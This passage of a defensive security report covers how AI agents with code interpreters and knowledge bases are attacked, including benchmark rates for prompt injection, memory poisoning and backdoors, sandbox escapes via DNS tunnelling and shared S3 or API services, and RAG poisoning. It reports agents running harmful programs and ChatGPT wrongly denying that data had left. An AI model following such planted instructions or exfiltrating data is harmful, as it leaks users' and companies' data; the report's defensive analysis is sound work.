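How long a change can last depends on the product. According to AWS's *Session management*, files in an AgentCore interpreter remain available throughout a session, which can last up to eight hours. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys when the session ends. This keeps users' sessions separate, but it would not protect the pump company if its analysis agent processed a whole morning's complaints in a single session. A malicious attachment to the first complaint could then corrupt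 the figures for all the others.

Other services keep an agent's work for longer. Anthropic saves the state of an idle container after about five minutes and lets a developer restore it within 30 days of its creation. Restoring it brings back the files and, in some configurations, the Python interpreter's variables. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a preview of an optional feature that preserves an agent's files after its computing environment shuts down. The feature is part of the service that hosts agents, not the code interpreter. Such storage lets an agent resume a long job, but anything an attacker left behind may also survive a restart.

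### How often agents run harmful programs

CIBER is the closest available measurement of how often an attacker can get a code interpreter agent to cause harm. Ba and colleagues tested six models in two agents on 25 risky scenarios, including reading sensitive files, deleting files and writing weak encryption. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code and then runs it in a sandbox, while OpenInterpreter gives the model direct, unfiltered access to a computer's command line. With one extra comparison, the benchmark came to 57,000 tests.

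An attack counted as successful only if a check inside the test container confirmed the harmful effect, so an agent that apologised but still ran the program counted as a security failure. The rates below are averages across models and agents for attacks written as ordinary instructions.

| Attack | What the attacker could change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | The record of earlier conversation | 73.3% |
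| Indirect prompt injection | The program the agent was about to run, or the output of a tool | 71.8% |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's message | 59.4% |
| Backdoor in the prompt | The system prompt, with a trigger word in the user's message | 20.3% |

These attackers had more access than someone submitting a customer ticket would. Memory poisoning required a forged conversation in which the agent had already obeyed harmful requests and been praised for it. The backdoor required write access to the developer's instructions.

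The figure for indirect injection also combines two tests. With OpenCodeInterpreter, Ba and colleagues replaced the model's finished program with a harmful one. The model had no chance to refuse, so the result measures only the agent's scan and sandbox. With OpenInterpreter, they put the attack into a tool's output, and the model had to read it and write the harmful program itself. This second test is closer to an attack through a ticket. The attack succeeded in 58.3% of tests with GPT-5-mini, 68.7% with GPT-4o and 69.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

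Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in both agents to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. Memory poisoning succeeded 87.1% of the time in OpenInterpreter and 66.9% in OpenCodeInterpreter, but the averages over all four attacks differed little (63.2% and 60.0%). The scan and sandbox helped against memory poisoning but left the overall rate high.

The paper also argues, on thin evidence, that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions more faithfully. Direct injection succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4o (70.3%) than against GPT-3.5 Turbo (67.5%), but GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the study, had the lowest overall attack success rate (48.0%). It also refused most often, in 22.5% of tests.

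A more useful finding concerns the kinds of harm that agents refused. Ba and colleagues gave each scenario a score,

security score = refusal rate − attack success rate

with both rates in percent. Explicit threats, such as destructive operations on the operating system, scored above zero, so agents refused them more often than the attacks succeeded. Scenarios that required technical knowledge to recognise, such as weak encryption, scored between 0 and −50. The lowest scores, below −50, went to actions that are harmful only in context, such as reading a sensitive file.

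The pump company should expect most attacks on its analysis agent to fall into that last group. The agent routinely opens invoices, and a program that opens them for an attacker may look the same as one that opens them for a clerk. Telling the two apart would require knowing who wanted the information and why, which is the confused-deputy problem again.

CIBER tested each agent alone, and CIRCLE did the same with each model. Neither benchmark covers a supervisor that passes a request to a code-executing agent, so the rates may not apply to groups of agents like those Triedman and colleagues attacked.

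### Can running code reduce the risk?

Some developers use code execution to keep data away from the model. Anthropic argued for this in November 2025 for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If the model writes a program that calls the tools, instead of calling them one at a time, the program can pass data from one tool to the next and return only a short result to the model's context. In Anthropic's example, the model sees only five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. Software around the agent can also replace names and e-mail addresses with placeholders before the model sees them.

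The token savings are well supported. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared the two approaches on 119 tasks with three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Writing programs cut token use by 70% to 90% and clearly raised the success rate for two of the models, while the third showed no reliable change. The study measured token use and task success, but not whether attacks became harder.

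A code interpreter may also improve security. If the pump company wants to know how many tickets mention each pump, a program can count them and return a table of numbers. The model never reads the tickets, so an instruction hidden in one of them cannot influence it. Customers' personal details also stay out of the model's context, so the agent cannot repeat them in an answer.

The benefit disappears if the program returns text that an attacker wrote. For example, a program that prints the five angriest complaints would put any instructions hidden in them into the agent's context. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes this risk for tool results in general.

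Error messages can do the same, even when the program's intended output is only a number. Felendler and colleagues built a malicious database tool that returned an error containing an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent added the error to its context to repair its program, and the researchers trace how this led to privilege escalation. In another of their four demonstrations, a misleading tool description made the agent write programs that always failed, and it rewrote them endlessly.

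They ran the demonstrations on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and conclude that code execution greatly enlarges the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can interfere. Some of the 16 classes of attack in their threat model do not depend on an interpreter. A false passkey, for example, would also mislead an agent that called fixed tools one at a time. Attacks in which outside text becomes part of a running program support their conclusion more strongly, because a fixed tool never executes its arguments.

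A program can use data that is kept out of the model's context, so an attacker who influences the model before it writes the code can have the program copy or alter records that the model never sees. The model may then have less chance to notice the attack because it lacks context. Malla and Siby explained the leaks in their teams of agents the same way. Anthropic itself warns that running model-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

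For a recurring task, a company can get the same benefit without an interpreter. The pump company's developers could write the program that finds duplicate charges once and offer it as a fixed tool. It would return only the order numbers to the model, and no ticket could make it do anything else. Analyses that nobody has planned would still need an interpreter.

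## How much does a sandbox contain?

A code interpreter runs programs that nobody has approved, so an organisation depends on the sandbox to limit the damage. A good sandbox makes it very hard for a program to take over the host computer. Keeping data inside is harder, because the code usually needs some outside service to do its work. In the leaks that researchers reported from commercial interpreters in 2025 and 2026, the data left through services that the sandbox's rules permitted, so nobody had to break the isolation between the sandbox and its host.

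### Containers, micro virtual machines and WebAssembly

Programs reach files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common types of sandbox differ mainly in what separates a program from the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the host. It has its own folders and network settings, and usually a cap on memory. Containers start quickly, but they share the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw could take over the host and every other container on it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, warns that agents make such flaws easier to target because they run arbitrary code by design. A tool called gVisor reduces the risk by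 handling most of a program's requests in a separate kernel that runs like an ordinary application. NVIDIA prefers it to a plain container but says its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

A micro virtual machine, or microVM, is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that takes over this kernel still has to get past the software and processor features that separate the virtual machine from the host. AWS runs AgentCore's code interpreter in microVMs built with its Firecracker software. Virtual machines need more time and memory than containers, though NVIDIA points out that this overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls.

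WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A runtime, such as the one in a web browser, executes the program in an isolated block of memory. The program can open a file or a network connection only if the host gives it a function for doing so. This makes WebAssembly lightweight and easy to restrict, but developers have to compile software for the format, and many existing libraries need adapting first. A flaw in the runtime could also let a program escape the sandbox.

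The type of sandbox affects how hard it is to break out, but it matters much less for attacks that don't require breaking out. For example, a program in a microVM with an open internet connection can send a file to an outside server without exploiting any flaw.

### The four boundaries

A sandbox has to control access to files, the network, credentials and other sessions.

The file boundary limits a program to the files placed in its environment. If the pump company keeps its payroll on another system, a manipulated analysis agent can't read it from the interpreter's disk. The agent can still misuse the files it received for the task, for example by altering invoice amounts before reporting the total.

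The network boundary stops a program from sending files to an outside computer or receiving commands from one, but it does not restrict the interpreter's ordinary output. If a program prints a customer's invoices, the text enters the analysis agent's context. It can then pass to the supervisor and the mail agent, which can email it to a stranger without the interpreter making a network connection.

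The credentials boundary only stops a program from using identities it doesn't need, so a manipulated agent can still misuse the others. If a developer attaches an execution role that may delete files in a storage area, the agent can delete those files even when the sandbox works as designed. The storage service checks only whether the role permits the request, so the agent becomes a confused deputy. Blocking internet access doesn't help, because the program must contact the storage service to do its legitimate work.

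The session boundary keeps one user's program away from another user's files. AgentCore enforces it by giving each session a separate microVM. But destroying the microVM does not undo changes the program made outside it. If a program corrupts a price list in shared storage, every employee who opens the list later gets the wrong prices.

### Role credentials in AgentCore

A developer who creates a custom AgentCore interpreter chooses one of three network modes. Public mode allows full internet access. AWS originally described Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external network access." VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private AWS network that the customer configures.

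In 2025, Nigel Sood tested the claim about Sandbox mode and published the results in Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*. AWS documented that a sandboxed interpreter could use S3, its storage service. Sood noticed that the interpreter called S3 over the network, so it needed credentials. He found them in the metadata service, an internal address from which the virtual machine gets its settings and temporary credentials. AWS rejected programs containing certain text associated with that address, but Sood could easily write the same request another way.

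He then used the credentials on his own computer. Sandbox mode had blocked the interpreter from contacting AWS's identity service, but the service accepted the same credentials from outside. The network mode had limited what the role could do only when the credentials were used inside the sandbox.

Sood's account already had permission to run code in the interpreter and read its output. An attacker who planted instructions in a customer's ticket would need a way to get the credentials out, such as the agent's reply or a gap in the network boundary.

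AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code in the virtual machine can obtain the credentials, whatever the network mode. It recommends giving the role no more privileges than the users who can invoke the interpreter have. By that rule, the pump company's interpreter should not be able to open the invoice store, because the service clerk can't. It can still work on the invoice lines that the finance agent supplies.

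A code interpreter doesn't need a role. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* recommends omitting the role when the code doesn't need to call AWS services, because the microVM then contains no role credentials to steal. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* found that AWS's ready-made interpreter came without role credentials. For tasks that follow a predictable pattern, Sood advises using a fixed tool instead of a code interpreter.

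Misuse of stolen credentials is also difficult to trace. AWS's audit log attributes any action taken with them to the interpreter, so a theft can look like routine work. BeyondTrust notes that by default the log records the creation of an interpreter but not the programs run in it. Customers can set it to record who ran code and when, but they have to turn on a separate application log to see the code.

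### Name lookups as a way out

The domain name system (DNS) translates domain names into numeric addresses. A program sends a name to a resolver, and if the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries a name server that the domain's owner controls. In DNS tunnelling, an attacker who owns a domain gets a program to look up a name in that domain that contains stolen data. The query carries the data to the attacker's name server, and the server's reply can carry an instruction back. This works even if the program can't connect directly to any outside computer.

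BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that Sandbox mode permitted lookups of any public name. Unit 42 found the same leak in a study separate from its test of Bedrock's multi-agent applications. The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak to AWS |
| October 20, 2025 | At AWS's request for fuller proof, BeyondTrust submits a demonstration of remote control through DNS |
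| November 1, 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix, and Unit 42 reports the leak |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation instead |
| February 14, 2026 | AWS introduces safer defaults for the metadata service |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS closes the leak, and BeyondTrust updates its article the next day |

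In BeyondTrust's demonstration, an agent read a spreadsheet with hidden instructions into its context, and the instructions influenced the program it wrote for the interpreter. The program received commands through DNS and used the interpreter's role to retrieve test files with customer records, access keys and revenue figures. A customer could attach a similar spreadsheet to a ticket at the pump company.

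The program could reach those files only because its role permitted it, and such roles were easy to create by accident. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every S3 storage bucket in the account and had full access to all the account's stored secrets. Unit 42 adds that the promise of isolation encouraged customers to give sandboxed interpreters more powerful roles than they would give interpreters with internet access. BeyondTrust demonstrated that the attack is possible but did not report how often the injection succeeds.

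DNS tunnelling is slow. BeyondTrust's version carried at most 45 bytes per lookup (60 encoded characters), so a one-megabyte file would take about 22,000 lookups, but a password or a customer's contact details would take only one or two.

Unit 42 discovered the leak by asking what AWS itself needed from the sandbox. The researchers found a web address for uploading service logs to S3, which suggested that the sandbox had to be able to look up some domain names. They tested an unrelated public name, and it resolved too. AWS later said it had enabled name resolution to support S3 operations. Its error was to let the sandbox look up every name when it needed only a few.

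### What AWS changed

AWS first acknowledged the problem and tried to fix it. It then withdrew the fix, decided that the behaviour was intended, and later stated publicly that the service was operating as expected. It revised the developer guide to state that a sandboxed interpreter could use S3 and resolve names, and recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation.

In February, AWS made version 2 of the metadata service the only version available to newly deployed agents. Version 2 requires a program to request a token before it can ask for credentials. This helps when an attacker tricks a web application into fetching an address, because the application usually can't make the token request. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* documents a setting that enforces version 2 for an agent's runtime, the environment that hosts the agent's own program.

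The change does little against a manipulated code interpreter, because it can run arbitrary code, including code that requests the token. BeyondTrust did this in a later study of privilege escalation and obtained the role's credentials.

The April fix closed the DNS leak. The current wording in AWS's *Resource management* is weaker than the original claim. It describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services," names S3 as the service available for data operations, and no longer mentions DNS.

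### The gaps that remained

Gebala (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026) independently tested the network modes on April 26, 2026. He ran the same checks in each mode, using his own AWS account in the Frankfurt region.

| Network mode | Could code look up outside names? | What could it connect to? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet |
| Sandbox | No | S3 |
| VPC without DNS filtering | Yes | AWS services for which he had added a private connection |
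| VPC with DNS filtering | No | AWS services for which he had added a private connection |

The result for Sandbox mode supports BeyondTrust's statement that AWS had closed the leak. Gebala believed AWS had closed it before Unit 42 published on April 7, but BeyondTrust dates the fix to April 15. His test came after both dates, so it can't show which is right, though BeyondTrust was in direct contact with AWS about the problem.

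The VPC result is more troubling because AWS had recommended that mode for complete isolation. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* states that a connected tool has no internet access by default. Gebala's network had no route to the internet, and direct connections to outside computers failed. But AWS's standard resolver still looked up outside domain names, which DNS tunnelling requires.

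Gebala did not demonstrate a complete leak, because he did not set up a name server to receive stolen data. After he added Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters lookups, the outside names no longer resolved, while AWS's own names still did. AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could use this service against DNS leaks in VPC mode, so customers have to configure part of the isolation themselves.

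After AWS fixed the DNS leak, Sood reported in Sonrai Security's *Global S3* that a sandboxed interpreter could still reach S3 storage belonging to any AWS customer. An attacker could create a storage area in a separate account, leave commands there for the interpreter to collect, and have it write the results back. Sood and BeyondTrust's researcher added this method to the earlier demonstration and again gained remote control of the interpreter.

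Gebala had anticipated something similar but thought it would work only if the execution role had permission to write to the attacker's storage, so he recommended limiting the role. Sood's test showed that this isn't enough, because the interpreter could read from and write to the attacker's storage without any execution role. A narrow role still limits what the program can collect from the company's own storage, but it doesn't protect files the agent has already copied into the sandbox.

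Sood stresses that S3 access is an intended feature and that AWS can't know which storage areas each customer needs. He recommends VPC mode with an endpoint policy, which limits the private connection to S3 to named storage areas. Together with DNS filtering, this closes both routes that researchers demonstrated. AWS appears to hold customers to a similar standard, since its automated compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode.

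VPC mode carries its own risk because it is designed to let code reach private resources, including databases and internal services that a sandboxed interpreter could not contact. The pump company would have to restrict these connections as carefully as external ones. Otherwise, moving its analysis agent to VPC mode to prevent a leak could give a manipulated program a route to its customer database.

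### A shared service in Claude's sandbox

A list of approved destinations can fail even if DNS is secure. Anthropic's Claude app has a code interpreter that can use the network, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that this access was on by default on certain plans. The default setting limited the interpreter to a short list of domains, mainly sites for downloading software libraries. The list also included Anthropic's API, which developers use to access Claude.

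In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* how an attacker could use that entry. A user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude copied text from one of the user's earlier conversations into a file, then ran a program that uploaded the file to Anthropic's storage. The program used the attacker's account key, so the file appeared in the attacker's account.

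The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was an approved destination. The filter did not check whose account the program was using. Each upload could contain up to 30 MB. Sending that much data by BeyondTrust's DNS method would take roughly 670,000 lookups.

The injection was less reliable than the channel. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused further versions until he revised them, and he gives no success rate. Claude's refusals made the attack harder, but the sandbox did not block the program once Claude ran it.

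Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as a model safety issue outside its disclosure programme. On October 30 it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the rejection on a process error. Its documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. That advice is weak protection for an automated system such as the pump company's, where no employee watches the interpreter.

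Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That would block the upload while preserving legitimate use of the API. The same weakness reappeared a few months later in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor used Anthropic's approved domain and an attacker's key to upload the files the agent could see.

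S3 created the same problem in AgentCore. In both cases, the provider approved a service that attackers can also use. Blocking all other destinations doesn't help unless the rule also limits which accounts or storage areas the program may use on the approved service.

### A DNS leak in ChatGPT

OpenAI's sandbox had the same kind of DNS gap as AgentCore's. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that ChatGPT's code environment blocked direct internet connections but still resolved external domain names. The researchers used this to extract data from conversations and to run commands in the environment.

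The attack began when a user pasted a malicious prompt into ChatGPT, perhaps from a website offering productivity tips. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In Check Point's demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms to a custom GPT acting as a doctor, and the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment.

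ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. It did not ask here because the data left through the code environment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Check Point says the model did not resist the transfer because it assumed the environment could not send data out. The pump company should therefore not rely on an agent to report whether data has left its sandbox.

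The commands that Check Point ran through DNS also bypassed the chat. Their results went straight to the attacker's server, so checks on ChatGPT's answers could not catch them.

According to Check Point, OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, more than a month before the findings appeared, so the attack should no longer work in that form. It is useful mainly as evidence that two major providers had restricted ordinary connections but left name resolution open.

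### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team wrote its guidance for coding agents, which often run on a developer's own computer with all of that person's permissions. It treats three controls as mandatory and recommends several more. They correspond to the four boundaries as follows:

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Boundary | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Network | Leaks through an approved service that an attacker can also use |
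| Block writing to files outside the workspace (the task's own folder) | Mandatory | Files | Damage to files in the workspace |
| Block all changes to the agent's configuration files | Mandatory | Files and sessions | Harmful settings that were already in a downloaded project |
| Block reading files outside the workspace | Recommended | Files | Misuse of files in the workspace |
| Supply only the secrets that a task requires | Recommended | Credentials | Any action that those secrets permit |
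| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Sessions | Harm done before the rebuild, and changes stored elsewhere |

NVIDIA doesn't let an agent change configuration files, even with the user's approval. A person must make any changes by hand. These files may lie inside the workspace, where an agent can normally write, and some contain commands that the agent's software runs automatically, often outside the sandbox. A manipulated agent that altered one could affect a later session or escape its limits.

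NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. The software around an agent can inspect a tool call before it starts, but it can't control the processes that the called program then launches. A limit set in the operating system applies to all of them.

NVIDIA recommends allowing DNS lookups only through designated trusted resolvers, but the resolver must also refuse names that the task doesn't require, as the DNS firewall did in Gebala's test. Otherwise, a legitimate resolver can pass lookups on to an attacker's name server, as happened in AgentCore and ChatGPT.

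None of the three mandatory controls limits what an agent can do with credentials. NVIDIA separately recommends starting the agent with no credentials and using a broker to issue short-lived ones for each task. For a hosted interpreter with access to company data, that recommendation matters as much as the mandatory controls. The pump company can leave its analysis agent's interpreter without an execution role as long as the finance agent supplies the invoice lines. If the developers later add a role so that the interpreter can fetch and update invoices itself, a manipulated program could read or overwrite every invoice the role covers, even with all three mandatory controls in place.

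## How can a knowledge base carry an attack and leak its contents?

An attacker can exploit even an agent that runs no code, because anyone who can add text to its knowledge base may be able to influence it. A search of the knowledge base can also show a user a document he has no right to open. These problems need different controls, because the first depends on who can write to the knowledge base and the second on whose permissions apply when an agent reads from it.

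### Who can write to the store

Many people can add text to a knowledge base without an account on it. If a company indexes its support tickets, every customer can add text, and if it indexes mailboxes, so can anyone who knows an employee's email address. A web crawler adds whatever page owners publish. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The paper also considers an insider who plants text in a company's private knowledge base.

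Even the pump company's invoice store, which looks safer than its support store, would contain outsiders' text if the billing system copied customers' delivery notes onto invoices. The company can keep tickets and manuals in separate stores, but the support agent still has to read the tickets, because the company built it to do that.

### What a planted document has to achieve

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted document when someone asks the question the attacker has in mind, and the document must then lead the model to produce the output the attacker wants. *AdversarialCoT* (2026), which tests attacks with a single planted document, measures the two stages separately. For one document and one question, the overall chance of success is

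P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model complies | retrieved)

A planted passage appears in the search results if it matches the query more closely than the weakest genuine passage that would otherwise be returned. Suppose a search returns five passages, and the fifth-best genuine one has a similarity score of 0.79. A planted passage that scores 0.86 replaces it. This is true whether the store holds ten thousand documents or ten million, as long as the fifth-best score is 0.79. A larger store may contain more close matches, which would raise the score to beat, but documents on other subjects offer no protection.

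Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, planting one text for each target question. The search returned the planted text less often when genuine documents scored higher, but the size of the collection had no visible effect. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. In a collection where that average was about 0.64, every attack succeeded.

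The planted text never reached the top five by itself, because it consisted of instructions unrelated to the question. Chang and colleagues used an automated search to find a short string of words that raised the text's similarity score. A string of five to ten tokens was enough for nearly perfect retrieval in seven of the collections, and finding one cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model.

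For this method to work, the attacker has to anticipate the question and have access to the embedding model that the search uses, or a similar one. Strings found with a small Qwen model got the text into the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. The researchers also tested only systems that rank by vector similarity. The attack might work less well on systems that add keyword matching or use a second model to reorder the results.

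An attacker may not need such a string if their text is already on the right subject. For example, a ticket about a double charge is naturally similar to a clerk's question about double charges.

Some studies report only how often the search returns planted text, which readers can easily mistake for how often the model then does what the attacker wanted. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) found that about 85% of prompts retrieved a planted rule after the attacker had added one. That rule made up 1.6% of the store, which implies that the store held only about 60 rules. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), 23 of the 48 records that an agent retrieved from its memory were planted.

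*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested false memories planted in an assistant's long-term memory. In one set of tests, attacks through similarity search succeeded 74.8% of the time when the user's later question was close to the attacker's goal, but only 8.5% when it was not. In another set, the search returned the planted memory for every question that was not close to the attacker's goal, yet the attack succeeded in only 27.5% of cases.

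### Planted falsehoods

A planted document can contain false information, such as an incorrect pressure limit for a pump or a new bank account for a supplier, or an instruction, such as to e-mail a customer's invoices to a stranger. The model uses the false information like any other passage. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, only the instruction can be an indirect prompt injection, because the definition requires the agent to follow instructions from an unauthorised source.

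The difference affects which defences can help. A filter that detects commands will not catch a false bank account number. Removing the agent's mail tool stops it from e-mailing the invoices, but an agent that pays suppliers needs its payment tool. Given a false account number, it would send the money to the wrong account while doing what the user asked.

PoisonedRAG, the best-known early attack of this kind, plants false information in a knowledge base used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, so that the search returns it, and another that supports the false answer. The attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the model.

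Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries. None of the five earlier methods they tested reached 70%.

When a search returns five passages, five planted texts can fill every place and leave the model with no genuine source. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. Chang and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG's method succeeded 58% of the time with a single planted text and the model LLaMA-2-7B. That is much lower than 97% but far from zero, perhaps because some searches returned no passage with the correct answer.

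Retrieving more passages could therefore weaken an attack by giving the model more genuine evidence. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) suggests this as a possibility for searches that return 10 or 20 passages, five of them planted, but does not present a measured drop in attack success. Retrieving more passages would also work poorly against planted instructions, because a model can obey one passage and still use the others to answer the question.

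Newer attacks are designed to work with fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one document per question, as AdversarialCoT does. Its retrieval figures should be read with caution because the paper counts a search as successful if it returns any planted document, even one written for a different question.

### Planted instructions in agents

Chang and colleagues also tested the whole path from a planted e-mail to a harmful action. They used real e-mails from the energy company Enron and had a model write ten questions that the owner of one mailbox might ask. For each question, they planted one e-mail among the real ones. It combined the optimised string with a copy of the question. The agent could search the mailbox, list contacts, send e-mail and run Python programs. Each rate below comes from 50 runs, five per question.

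| Result the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent sends an e-mail with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent copies the attack into the e-mail it sends | 18% | 64% |
| One agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| A group of agents runs such a program | 80% | 36% |

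The search returned the planted e-mail in at least 98% of cases, so the large differences come from what the models did after reading it. GPT-4o usually refused to run an obviously harmful program by itself, but it readily sent e-mail, which is a routine action for an assistant with a mailbox. The pump company should also expect its own agents to be more likely to follow a planted request that resembles their normal work than one that looks like an attack.

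GPT-4o ran the program 2% of the time with one agent and 80% of the time with a group. Chang and colleagues suggest that the code-executing agent treated the program as a harmless request from another agent because it never saw the planted e-mail. But they also rewrote the planted instructions for the group, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from adding agents. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

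Agents often reword a question before searching, which can keep the search from returning an attacker's text. In the test of self-copying e-mails, the search returned the e-mail in 56% of GPT-4o's runs when only a copy of the user's question preceded the instructions, and every time with the optimised string.

### Whose permissions apply when an agent reads

A knowledge base can leak without any planted text. Suppose the pump company connects an agent to its contracts through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to an employee. The account can read every contract because the agent has to answer questions from every department. When a warehouse worker asks what the company pays for steel, the store checks only the service account's permissions and returns the passage. The agent then gives him the price from a contract that he could not have opened himself. The worker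 has not attacked the system and may not know that the price was confidential.

Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a graph, G = (S, R). S is the set of sources, which includes users, files, tools and the agent itself, and R is the set of permitted connections between them. If the pair (user A, calendar A) is in R, user A may access that calendar. The agent has its own connections, which it is supposed to use on behalf of authenticated users.

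A safer rule would return document d to user u only if

(u, d) ∈ R and (agent, d) ∈ R

so the agent could never show a user more than he could open himself. The system has to take the user's identity from his login and carry it along with the request, through the supervisor to the agent that searches. If the model supplies the user's name as an argument, an attacker's text can change it.

The rule would also block some intended uses, including the finance agent's invoice checks for the pump company's service clerk. The company could make a narrow exception for these checks, such as a fixed tool that returns only the invoices of the customer whose complaint is open. A general search under the service account would be simpler to build, but it would give the clerk indirect access to every customer's invoices.

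### Filtering before or after ranking

Developers often enforce such a rule by labeling each chunk with metadata, such as the groups allowed to read the original document. A filter then compares these labels with the user's groups. This works as access control only if software outside the model applies the filter to every search and takes the user's groups from their login. A filter the model can omit may improve the results, but it doesn't protect the documents.

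The system can filter out passages the user may not read before or after it ranks them. Suppose the five closest matches to an employee's question include four that she may not read. If the system filters after ranking, she gets one passage. If it filters first, she can get five, as long as the store has that many permitted passages on the subject.

Filtering after retrieval works especially badly for users with narrow permissions. If an employee may read 20% of the relevant passages and the system retrieves five, one passes the filter on average. If the passages are independent, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none passes, even when the store contains passages that would have answered her question. A developer can compensate by retrieving 50 candidates and keeping the best five that the user may read, but a user with very few permissions may still get too few.

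Missing results can also suggest that restricted documents on a subject exist. An employee whose searches normally return five passages might suspect this when a search for "redundancies at the northern depot" returns none. Filtering first avoids this clue because restricted documents never take up a place in the results. However, it requires an index that can search only part of its contents efficiently, and some indexes become slower or less accurate when a filter excludes most of the store.

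Whichever order a developer chooses, the filter has to run before the model reads the passages. Once a forbidden passage is in the context, the model may repeat it in a paraphrase that a later check would not detect.

Whether the system filters by permission before or after ranking also affects planted documents, which an attacker will usually place where many employees can read them. Suppose the fifth-best passage in the store scores 0.84, while the fifth-best passage a clerk may read scores 0.76. A planted ticket scoring 0.80 would reach her only if the system filters first. A ticket scoring 0.86 would enter the results either way, but if the system filters afterwards and removes the other four passages, the model has only the ticket. Neither order is always safer against planted text, because permission filters check who may read a passage, not whether it is trustworthy.

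### Old permissions and generated summaries

The labels in an index are copies of the permissions in the original system, and they can be out of date. Suppose a manager removes an employee's access to the contracts at 10 a.m., but the index doesn't update its labels until midnight. For 14 hours, the employee can still get answers from those contracts, whether the system filters before or after ranking, because both methods rely on the outdated labels.

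To close this gap, the system can check the user's current permissions in the original document store after choosing the best passages, and drop any passage whose source the user can no longer open. Five passages require at most five requests. This check can't recover a document that the employee gained access to that morning, because the old label has already excluded it, but that error is inconvenient and doesn't leak anything.

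Summaries are harder to control because a summary is a new document. Suppose an agent summarises a confidential contract together with a public product manual and saves the result in a store that all staff can search. The contract remains restricted, but any staff member can now find its price terms in the summary. The filter works correctly but still lets the terms through because the summary is mislabelled.

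A safe default is to let people read a summary only if they may read all of its sources. If 40 employees may read one source, 12 may read another and 5 may read both, the summary should be open to those 5. The company also has to delete or regenerate summaries when permissions on a source change. Under this rule, a summary of many restricted documents may end up with no permitted readers, and a person would then have to review it and decide whether it is general enough to share.

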